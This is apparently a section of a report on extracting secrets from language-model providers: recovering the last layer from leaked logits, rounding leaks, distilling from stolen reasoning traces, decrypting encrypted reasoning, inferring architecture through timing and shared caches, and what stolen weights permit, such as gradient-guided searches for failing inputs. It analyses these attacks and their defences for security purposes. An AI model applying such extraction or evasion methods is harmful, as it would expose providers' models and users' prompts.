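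More data can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. Most models scale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the last multiplication, so these vectors lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Finding the ellipsoid's shape determines W except for an unknown rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated that the queries for this would cost $1,056 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 model, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The computation is an even bigger obstacle because its running time grows with the sixth power of the width. They extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model. A thief with a stolen log would avoid the query costs but would still have to do all of the computation.

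The layers beneath the last one may be impossible to recover from any number of recorded predictions, because very different versions of a layer can produce the same outputs. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) showed this in a toy model with one extra layer and a width of 64. He could change 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one of that layer's matrices without affecting the outputs, because the inputs never used them. He could also add two units that cancelled each other out, so the outputs did not determine even the layer's size. Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic models.

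A model with a public body and a private last layer is much more exposed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied this case in 2021, according to Carlini and colleagues. The thief can run each logged prompt through the public layers to compute its internal vector. Each recorded logit then gives a linear equation in W, as in logistic regression, which removes the h × h ambiguity. This requires the log to include the prompts, as chat logs normally do.

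### How large a stolen log has to be

The attacks on OpenAI's models relied on two features of its public interface. Customers could request the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and they could raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called logit bias. By raising a few tokens at a time, the researchers could bring every token in the vocabulary into the top five. After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues' ellipsoid paper, by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

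These restrictions limit what the interface returns, but the server still computes every logit for every token. A stolen log contains whatever the company chose to record, including records from before it tightened the interface. Rate limits, account suspensions and monitoring for unusual traffic don't help either, because the thief sends no requests to the model. The only defences that still work are those that change the numbers before the server logs them. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding fake dimensions to the last layer to make a model look wider than it is, and a log written after that step would contain the same false width.

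The number of values in each record matters most. Each record adds h unknowns, the entries of its internal vector, where h is the model's width. A log that keeps only the 20 most likely tokens supplies 20 equations per record, while a model with a width of 2,880 adds 2,880 unknowns. The rank argument won't work on such a log, even if it covers billions of tokens. To find the width, a thief needs values for the same set of more than h tokens in every record. To recover the whole last layer, the thief needs about h records that cover the full vocabulary.

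At two bytes per value, the minimum sizes are small:

| Model | Width h | Vocabulary l | Log needed for the width (h × h values) | Log needed for the last layer (h × l values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 101,281 | 5 MB | 0.3 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 17 MB | 1.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 129,280 | 103 MB | 1.9 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 134 MB | 2.1 GB |

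Each generated token produces one record, so for gpt-oss-120b the last column corresponds to three replies of about 1,000 tokens each. Collecting the same values through an interface that reveals four new logits per request would take about 145 million requests. A careful attacker would want several times the minimum number of records, from many conversations, because neighbouring tokens in one reply may produce similar internal vectors.

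Rounding the logged values would probably do little to hide the model's width. When Khilar added random noise to his toy model's logits, he still recovered the correct width even with noise as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

Serving logs probably don't hold such complete records, because the records take up so much space. Distillation datasets are more likely to contain them, although developers can compute the teacher's probabilities during training without saving them. An intruder who reaches that storage might also find the weights nearby and not need to reconstruct anything. The rank argument matters most when someone has copied a debugging file or research dataset to a less protected place. Such records can also help an outsider work out the prompts behind them, which is a risk to users.

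### Rankings as a source of leaks and as a signature

Providers could try to limit the damage by storing only the ranking of tokens from most to least likely, without their probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that full rankings still reveal the model's width and an approximate version of its last layer. If two tokens' scores tend to rise and fall together across prompts, their positions in the ranking do too, and these correlations have the same low-rank structure as the logits.

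The method needs far more data than the one based on logits. The researchers used up to 65,536 rankings for Pythia-70M, a model with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304. At two bytes per entry, those rankings take up 6.6 GB, whereas about 50 MB of logits would give the layer almost exactly. The method also assumes that the model's internal vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is only roughly true of real models. It works poorly if the log stores only the top of each ranking. For Pythia-70M, the recovered layer was less accurate than the layer of a sister model trained on nearly the same data, unless the rankings covered about 16,000 tokens or more.

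Rankings can also identify a model. In the toy model with four tokens, the score of token 1 is always the average of the scores of tokens 2 and 4, as in all three rows of the table. Token 1 therefore always ranks between them, and only 8 of the 24 orderings can occur. A log with token 1 ranked first must have come from another model. With a real vocabulary, the share of orderings that a model can produce is so small that a full ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other.

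Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues suggest using this to check alleged leaks. If someone posts a file that they claim contains a private model's weights, an investigator can collect a few rankings from the real model and test whether the posted last layer could have produced them. If it could not, the weights are not the real ones. If it could, whoever posted the file must have had access to the real parameters, because the researchers proved that constructing a different matrix to fit a given set of rankings is computationally intractable in the worst case. When they tried this with small random matrices, they usually failed to fit more than about 50 rankings, and the successful fits didn't match any new rankings from the original.

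The test works only on an unmodified copy. After a single step of further training, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the new version could not produce any of the original Pythia-70M's full rankings. Even brief fine-tuning would therefore hide a stolen model from the test. The signature is better suited to checking whether a leaked file is genuine than to tracing where a model went afterwards.

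The same group's earlier work on ellipsoids gives a similar check for probability records. A single record covering the whole vocabulary is enough to identify which of several known models produced it, so a company could confirm whether a supposedly stolen log came from its own systems.

### A leak through rounding

Even full log-probabilities do not include the constant that separates them from the logits. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that a customer who sees only which token the model picks can recover this constant because of how ordinary computer arithmetic works.

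Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so they round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.001 to 9.998 gives 9.999, but adding 0.001 to 10.01 still gives 10.01. When an interface lets customers adjust token scores (logits), the effect of a tiny adjustment therefore depends on the size of the original score. The same adjustment can affect two sets of logits differently even if their probabilities are identical, and a series of such tests determines the original score.

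Chen and Gong tested this on 11 public models with between 14 million and 4 billion parameters. Their method recovered the exact logits for 632 of 704 inputs and gave no wrong answers. When they allowed larger adjustments, it succeeded on all 704. They then extracted the complete last layer of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64, up to the usual h × h ambiguity. This took about 14,300 token choices for each of at least 96 inputs, or roughly 1.4 million in total.

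The researchers ran the experiments on servers they controlled. When they changed how many requests the server processed together, the scores shifted slightly, which would make the method harder to use on a busy commercial service. They also propose a simple fix, in which the server subtracts the highest score from all the others before it applies a customer's adjustment. This removes the constant, and in their tests it removed every difference they had been able to detect.

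The rounding method requires sending specially chosen requests, so a thief couldn't use it on recorded log-probabilities. Recorded raw logits would already contain the constant. Companies that record model outputs would reveal slightly less if they converted logits to log-probabilities first, although the rank argument applies to both.

### Teaching a copy from leaked outputs

Besides recovering exact parameters, someone can use leaked predictions to train another model to imitate them. Even a log too narrow for the rank argument is useful for imitation.

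A plain chat log shows which token the model picked at each step, whereas a probability record also shows how likely the alternatives were. In the earlier example, the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An observer with only the text would need to see the model answer the same prompt about 2,200 times to estimate the first probability to within about one percentage point, while a single record contains all three. The top few tokens usually carry most of the information, and here the top two account for 91% of the probability. Logging only the most likely tokens therefore makes the last layer hard to recover but does little to prevent imitation.

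Reasoning traces help for a similar reason. The answer to a difficult maths problem may be a single line that doesn't show a student model how to reach it. A trace shows how the teacher broke the problem down, which intermediate results it found and where it changed approach. Training on the trace lets the student imitate those steps.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the difference. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher because its traces are visible, and trained two small open models on its responses to 10,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of problems each student then solved on MATH500, a test of competition mathematics, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

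| Training material | Qwen 7B, MATH500 | Qwen 7B, JEEBench | Llama 8B, MATH500 | Llama 8B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| Answers and real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on answers alone lowered Qwen's scores on both MATH500 and JEEBench. Training on real traces greatly improved Qwen's JEEBench score and Llama's MATH500 score, raised Llama's JEEBench score by about seven points, and hardly changed Qwen's MATH500 score. The students remained far behind R1, which solved 91.6% of MATH500 and 87.1% of JEEBench. On a coding test, even real traces lowered Llama's score, possibly because the style of reasoning didn't suit the task.

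The "reconstructed" row is Zhang and colleagues' attack. They used traces from a weaker open model to train a model to write a plausible trace from a question, an answer and a summary of the reasoning. Because the attack needs only what a provider already shows its customers, the gap between the last two rows is a rough estimate of how much a leak of the real traces would add. The gap is seven points for Qwen on JEEBench, nine for Llama on MATH500, and close to zero in the other two columns.

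Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and paid $173.28 for 10,000 responses. Training on the reconstructed traces raised Qwen's MATH500 score to 76.0%, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone. Yet R1's own traces, which are free, gave 72.2% on MATH500 and the same JEEBench score as the reconstructed ones. Stolen traces are therefore of little use if an open model of similar strength exists. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to help most when the closed model is much better than anything the attacker can run.

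A breached chat log can serve as a set of training examples, though of mixed quality. If half of the 46.5 million messages that CodeWall counted in Lilli were replies, there were some 23 million of them, far more than the 25,000 or fewer queries in these experiments. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid, that many would cost about $400,000, and probably less, since ordinary chat replies are shorter than worked solutions. But the replies would mostly come without traces or probabilities, and the Qwen results suggest that training on answers alone can do more harm than good. Lilli used outside providers' models, so a break-in at a customer can leak a little of a provider's model even if the provider's own systems are secure.

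### Stolen reasoning traces

Providers have tried to keep reasoning traces from customers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned the reasoning as encrypted text, which the customer's software sent back with the next request so that the providers didn't have to store it. In August 2026 the researchers reported that a weakness in how all three companies handled this text had let an ordinary customer recover the reasoning in readable form.

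The recovered traces could not be compared with the originals, but their lengths could be checked, because providers bill for reasoning and report how many tokens it took. On 120 programming problems, the lengths closely tracked the reported counts for most inputs. This is good evidence that the traces were complete, though it can't prove that every word was right. The traces were also more detailed than the summaries customers normally see. Some recovered OpenAI traces were in a hard-to-follow shorthand and might be less useful for training another model.

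The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 traces of up to 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720. They also recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning, some containing personal details and passwords, from the encrypted blocks in 6,708 sessions that developers had posted online. An attacker would not have to query the model that wrote the traces, so a provider watching that model for suspicious requests might not notice the attack.

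The encrypted blocks were safe to publish only as long as nobody could read them. Companies that keep old logs face a similar risk, because a thief can hold on to encrypted data until someone finds a way to decode it. In this case, the decoding method may no longer work. Another researcher, Green, had reported a related weakness in May 2026 and said the providers did not acknowledge that it had security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues reported theirs, all three providers acknowledged receipt, and the attacks then stopped working. The paper does not describe what each company changed.

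In October 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported another flaw, this one in compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation. The flaw had let researchers at Xint move reasoning traces between OpenAI models.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the traces on their own servers and give customers only a random reference number. That would end this kind of attack, but it would also put a large collection of readable traces in one place, where an intruder could take them all at once. The paper also recommends tying each encrypted block to one user and one conversation, which avoids the central collection.

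### Allegations of large-scale distillation

Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling its Claude models. In September, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

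Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of this in Moonshot's Kimi K3. When they started its reasoning with a short fragment of recovered reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, its style moved towards Claude's, and in some cases its visible answer was almost identical to Claude's. Training on Claude's reasoning would explain this, but so could training on Claude's ordinary answers or on the large amount of Claude-written text online. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, is quoted in The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?* as saying "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior", although he added that the results were consistent with distillation.

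Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do distil models, and the practice is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competitors. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

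Anthropic's accusation concerns responses that the companies allegedly obtained by querying Claude. A provider can respond to such querying by closing accounts, limiting requests or enforcing its terms of service. None of these measures would stop someone from training on a stolen log, and the provider might not find out unless the new model's outputs revealed it.

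## What an attacker gains from the architecture

A thief can train an imitation of a model from a stolen log of its predictions. A stolen architecture is less immediately useful because a configuration file gives the dimensions of the model's matrices but not the numbers inside them. It can still help a competitor build a model or help someone prepare an attack on the service.

### What a competitor saves

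According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers usually keep secret a model's width, depth and total size, which together determine how much memory it needs, what it costs to run and how capable it is. A competitor who obtains these figures learns which combination the developer considered worth a full training run, and can skip some of the smaller trial runs that led to it. A configuration file lists only the chosen design, but staff discussions like those stolen from OpenAI in 2023 might also reveal which designs failed and why.

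A design also reveals something about the developer's costs. Ellis and colleagues estimate a model's parameter count P with a formula for the most common type of layer, which comes from Meta's Llama models. Leaving out one tiny term, it is

P ≈ 2lh + L(2 + 2r + 3m)h²

Here l is the vocabulary size, h the width and L the number of layers, while r and m are two ratios that describe the inside of a layer. The first term covers the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits. For Llama 3 8B, l is 128,256, h is 4,096, L is 32, r is 1/4 and m is 3.5. The first term is 1.05 billion and the second 6.98 billion, for a total of 8.03 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 16 GB of memory. A rival can use such figures to estimate the provider's cost per reply and profit margin. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić,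 2026) suggests that this gives providers a commercial reason to hide their models' sizes.

A competitor who learns the architecture still has to pay for training data, computing power and people who can keep a large training run going. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 100 open models with known release dates on obscure facts and found that newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. Reasoning scores at a given size did improve over the same period. Copying a good design may therefore give the competitor a model that reasons better for its size, but matching the original's factual knowledge takes a similar number of parameters and the data to train them.

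Much of the design may not be secret. Ellis and colleagues could apply one formula to many models because most developers use Llama-style layers. DeepSeek and OpenAI have also published complete designs that anyone can copy. A rival would learn little beyond the model's scale from a leaked design that follows the usual pattern, but an unusual design would be more useful.

### Choosing a stand-in

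An attacker can use a leaked design to choose a similar model to practise on. The classic experiments involve image classifiers, which researchers can fool by altering a picture so slightly that people hardly notice. Working out the best alteration requires the classifier's parameters. Attackers who lack them work out an alteration on another model and hope it also fools the target.

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2018) tested whether knowing the target's type helps an attacker. The researchers used 19 public classifiers from five families, such as ResNet and VGG. Their software identified a classifier's family from its answers to 100 pictures 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered pictures using stand-in classifiers, either from the right family or from all five. The target classifiers got about 31% of the unaltered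 pictures wrong.

The 2019 study *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* pursued the harder goal of making a classifier give one particular wrong answer. The study used a profiling tool to simulate the traffic between a graphics chip and its memory, and reconstructed the design of the classifier, ResNet18, from that traffic. It then trained stand-ins with the reconstructed design.

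| What the attacker knew | Any wrong answer (2018) | A chosen wrong answer (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the design | 82.2% | 14.6–25.5% |
| The family | 86.2% | 43% |
| The reconstructed design | not tested | 75.9% |
| The parameters | 100% | not tested |

In the 2018 experiment, knowing the target's family raised the error rate by only four points, while having the parameters added almost fourteen more. For ResNet targets, knowing the family raised the error rate from 75% to 87%, but for SqueezeNet targets, stand-ins from mixed families did better than stand-ins from the same family, at 70% against 64%. Knowing the design made a much bigger difference in the 2019 study, probably because making a model give a particular wrong answer depends more on the target's details.

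These percentages don't transfer to chatbots. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that virtually all chat models are decoder-only Transformers, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. An attacker therefore already knows the model's family. Training a stand-in with the exact design was easy for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it would cost about as much as training the original. Recent work on language models measures how well outsiders can infer a design but does not establish how much that would help an attack.

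A leak would help an attacker much more if it showed that a service runs a fine-tuned version of a public model. The attacker could then download the original, which is probably closer to the service's model than any stand-in trained from scratch. For a company that builds on other developers' models, the name of the base model may be more sensitive than the number of layers.

Knowing a model's design also helps an attacker plan. By the rank argument in the previous section, an attacker needs about h records covering the full vocabulary, where h is the model's width, so anyone who knows the width can work out in advance how much data to collect. By Ellis and colleagues' formula, the 2024 extraction attack on a model with a width of 4,096 and Llama 3's vocabulary would take about 17 billion tokens. Configuration files and model code also name the components in use, so an attacker can look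 for known faults in those components first.

### What the tokenizer reveals

The tokenizer is part of the design, and it reflects the text its developer collected. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text into a new token, saving the merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this order reveals the proportions of different kinds of text in the sample.

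Suppose a developer trains a tokenizer on English prose and program code, and the share of code is a. The table gives made-up counts for three pairs per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 20 | 4 |
| semicolon and line break | 0 | 12 |
| "i" and "n" | 8 | 6 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" before the semicolon pair, "th" was at least as common in the mixture, so 20(1 − a) + 4a ≥ 12a, where a is the share of code, and a is at most 71%. If it merged the semicolon pair before "in", then 12a ≥ 8(1 − a) + 6a, and a is at least 57%. These two comparisons put the share of code between 57% and 71%, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges to compare.

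Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and 1.3 points for mixtures of five sources, such as books, web pages and code. They then applied it to commercial tokenizers and estimated that 63% of the sample for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these figures directly, although the method's results for older models agreed with what their developers had published. The sample may also differ from the data that trained the model.

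The mixture of training data, which can be estimated from a tokenizer, matters to competitors because choosing it takes extensive experiments that few organisations can afford. It can also tell an attacker which kinds of text to try first in membership inference. But many developers of closed models publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate their bills, and a breach of those tokenizers reveals nothing new. Competitors do reuse published tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues found that the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's.

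### Measuring a design through the public interface

Ellis and colleagues asked what an outsider could still learn if the interfaces that providers restricted after the 2024 attacks return only the log-probability of the token the model picked. Their method, NightVision, first estimates the model's width. It repeatedly sends thousands of prompts for which the model has no strong guess, so that many different tokens come up. Eventually the same tokens appear under enough prompts to fill a complete table of log-probabilities, and the rank argument applies. Because the table is noisy, the count of independent rows shows no sharp drop, so the software has to look for a bend in a smooth curve.

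NightVision then estimates the depth from response times. For a very long input, the time T before the first token appears is roughly

T ≈ βLn²h + α

where n is the input length and β and α are constants that the researchers fitted on open models. If two models have the same width and run on the same equipment, the one whose response time grows twice as fast with n² has about twice as many layers. The parameter count then follows from the formula given earlier.

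Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average, with four exact and the worst off by 49% to 64%. For models above three billion parameters, average errors in depth and parameter count reached about 53%, even when the researchers supplied the true width. With an error of that size, the estimate for a 100-billion-parameter model could fall anywhere from 47 to 153 billion. The timing constants also depend on the hardware and software, and one family, Qwen 3.5, needed a different β from the rest. A commercial provider's equipment could introduce further errors, which the experiments did not measure.

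In practice, the method needed more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. In late 2024, Gu and colleagues paid $0.05 to $0.25 per million prompt tokens for small chat models. At those prices, 2 × 10¹¹ tokens cost $10,000 to $50,000, and 4 × 10¹¹ cost $20,000 to $100,000. These prices are two years old, and flagship models cost more. At $5 per million tokens, 2 × 10¹¹ tokens would cost $1 million.

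The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the money. NightVision's largest runs used about 40 tokens per request, so 2 × 10¹¹ tokens would take about five billion requests, or 58 days at a thousand per second, which a provider would probably notice. NightVision's width estimate also fails if the provider returns no log-probabilities, and by late 2025 most major providers didn't. A leaked configuration file gives the exact width and depth without this effort, so when a provider tightly restricts its interface, an attacker can learn much more from a breach than an outsider could infer.

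### Estimating size from memory

Another approach estimates a model's size from the facts it can reproduce, using only its text replies. *Physics of Language Models* puts the storage limit at about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so an eight-billion-parameter model can hold at most about 2 GB of facts.

Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, measured how the scores of 93 open models rose with their size, and used that relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models. The 90% interval for these estimates runs from about one third to three times the predicted size.

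Such estimates are fragile. Two researchers re-ran the first version of the study for the LessWrong post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that its code set negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and showed that reasonable scoring choices gave estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, adding that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised study reports ranges instead of single figures.

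Nikolić's method is more cautious. It takes short fragments from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and measures how often a model predicts the next word. Larger models remember more of these texts. When Nikolić left out each of 19 conventional open models in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a minimum size, which was between 11% and 86% of the true size for the 16 open models tested. Among closed models, Nikolić estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion.

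Each model took 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at late-2024 prices. An outsider can therefore get a rough minimum cheaply, but it leaves a wide range of possibilities that a leak would settle.

Estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo show how these methods can complement each other. Finlayson and colleagues measured its width as between 4,600 and 4,650, then rounded down to 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measurement. Open models of that width have about seven billion parameters, so the researchers guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo uses a similar number for each token. Nikolić's best estimate is 17 billion in total, with a minimum of nine billion. Both could be right if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Finlayson and colleagues allowed, or if OpenAI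 changed the model between the two studies.

### Response times and shared caches

Response times can also reveal a model's type. A server replies faster when it can reuse intermediate numbers saved from an earlier prompt, which is called caching. Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 by comparing reply times for new prompts and for prompts whose opening they had sent before, and they detected caching at eight.

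OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into a list of numbers for use in search. In tests, it replied faster to a prompt that shared only its opening with an earlier one, because it reused computation from the earlier prompt. Such reuse is possible only if each token draws solely on earlier tokens, so the model must be decoder-only, assuming it is a Transformer. OpenAI had not published this, so the test leaked a small detail of the architecture. For a chat model, the same test would only confirm what is already widely assumed.

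The caches were a bigger risk to users. At seven providers, customers shared a cache with strangers, so a fast reply could show that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Gu and colleagues tried to recover whole prompts this way but could not make it practical. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes.

Customers can end up sharing a cache again when they reach a model through an intermediary. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept different customers' caches separate. But OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, used its own login for all of its customers, so each provider treated them as one. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported a cache match with another customer's prompt in every test where one was expected, while OpenAI did so in 4.8% of tests. The caches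 were separate again when customers supplied their own logins. Fahey warns that attackers could reconstruct system prompts, but the experiments only detected whether prompts began with the same text. Gu and colleagues' failed attempt suggests that full recovery would be hard.

### How much harm a leaked design does

Finlayson and colleagues consider the harm small. They argue that knowing a model's width does not let a competitor recover its output layer or improve a model of its own. They also see benefits for customers. The pattern of a model's outputs changes when its last layer does, so an auditor could use the pattern to detect an unannounced update, or to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. Nikolić adds that without knowing a model's size, nobody can tell whether it beats a rival because of better methods or because it is bigger.

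These are good arguments for publishing such details, but they apply less well to theft. A thief may keep the information or sell it to one competitor, and auditors and customers benefit only if they get it. The argument about width also doesn't cover a breach that takes the layer counts, mixture-of-experts settings, model code and notes on failed experiments. Together these could save a competitor a significant amount of money, although it would still have to train the model.

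Developers seem to think the details matter. OpenAI asked for two widths to be kept unpublished, and developers added restrictions after the 2024 attack, although some of that caution was probably about the last layer. A leaked design does the most harm before rivals have committed to designs of their own, and much less once the developer has moved on to a newer model.

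## What an attacker gains from the parameters

A thief who has only a model's architecture still has to train the model. The parameters, also called weights, are the result of that training, and together with the architecture they make up the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they combine everything that made the model expensive, including computing power, training data and better methods. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model.

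The weight file may supply much of the architecture too, because it stores the parameters as matrices and records the name and dimensions of each matrix. In Llama 3 70B, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors is 128,256 by 8,192, which gives the vocabulary size and the model's width. A similar set of matrices repeats 80 times, once for each layer. The dimensions don't show some details, such as which function a layer applies between two matrix multiplications. But developers of conventional models choose from only a few such functions, and a thief could try each one until the model wrote sensible text. An unusual design would take longer to work out.

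RAND considers the weights easier to protect than the design. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many employees need to know it, whereas hardly anyone needs to read the whole weight file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that a company generally can't isolate its methods as a single digital object, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. The weights are a single file that a developer can lock away, but a thief who gets it gets everything the model can do. The thief doesn't get the training data or methods, which makes it harder to build a successor.

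### What a holder can do

Customers of a chatbot service need an account, pay for each token, agree to usage rules and leave a record of their requests. Someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computers does none of this. The developer's safeguards do not bind them either, as the Greek news site Protothema noted in December 2026. RAND estimated the computing cost at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

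Anyone who has the parameters can also see outputs that the provider hides, including the full set of logits and the complete reasoning trace for any prompt. They can generate as much of this prediction data as they like and use it to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

Attackers can also retrain the model, for example to improve it in a particular language or technical field. Training requires the parameters because it calculates how a small change in each one would affect the loss. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer has to send them the training data, and the provider can refuse the job.

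The same kind of calculation shows how the output depends on the input. The result is a gradient, a list with one number for each part of the input, showing how fast and in which direction the output moves when that part changes slightly. For the logistic regression copied earlier, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the gradient of the probability p is

(∂p/∂x₁, ∂p/∂x₂) = p(1 − p) · (w₁, w₂)

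At the input (0, 0), the probability p is 0.6225, so its gradient is (0.470, −0.235). A small increase in x₁ raises p about twice as much as the same increase in x₂ lowers it.

An outsider without the parameters can only estimate the gradient. They could request the probability at (0, 0) and at (0.01, 0), get 0.62246 and 0.62715, and divide the difference by 0.01. The result, 0.469, is nearly right, but this method needs an extra query for each feature, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Other methods give a rough estimate from fewer queries, but someone with the parameters can compute the exact gradient in a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much work as a few predictions. If the service rounds the probabilities to two decimal places, they become 0.62 and 0.63, and the outsider's estimate becomes 1.0, more than twice the true value.

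An outsider is at a greater disadvantage with text, because nobody can change a token slightly. A 20-token prompt in Llama 3's vocabulary has about 2.6 million possible single-token replacements, and an outsider must send a request to test each one. Someone who has the parameters can use gradients to narrow the search. The gradients are only a rough guide, since replacing a token is a large change, but they can check the candidates on their own copy with very little computing. The image experiments described earlier suggest how much exact gradients help, since only attackers who had the parameters fooled the classifier every time.

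A thief can study a private copy for months without the provider noticing, looking for inputs that make the model fail, then use the best ones on the live service in a handful of requests. This works best while the service still runs the stolen version, because a retrained model may respond differently. The thief can also search the copy for memorised training text without being watched.

### Which thieves could run the model

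The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Llama 3 70B has 70.6 billion parameters by the formula given earlier, which take up 141 GB at 16 bits each, or 35 GB when compressed to four bits each.

A computer that runs the model must hold all of this in memory, plus the intermediate numbers it saves for each token of the conversation. In Llama's design, each layer saves 2rh numbers per token, where h is the width and r, a ratio from the earlier formula, is 1/8 here. That makes 2,048 numbers in each of 80 layers, which take up about 0.33 MB per token at two bytes per number. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds 2.6 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens adds 42 GB.

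The table shows the minimum number of graphics cards with 80 GB of memory needed to hold each model and one short conversation. The last row is a hypothetical model because developers of the strongest closed models keep the models' sizes secret.

| Model | Parameters | File at 16 bits | Cards | File at 4 bits | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.03 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
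| Llama 3 70B | 70.6 billion | 141 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 26 | 500 GB | 7 |

Almost anyone could run the smallest model, since a 4 GB file fits on an ordinary laptop. The compressed 70-billion-parameter model would fit in the memory of a good desktop computer, but it would run slowly because the computer has to read all 35 GB to generate each token. Memory that delivers 70 GB per second allows at most two tokens per second. A graphics card that reads 2,000 GB per second could reach 57 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models run faster than their size suggests because they use only a few experts for each token, although the computer still has to store all of them.

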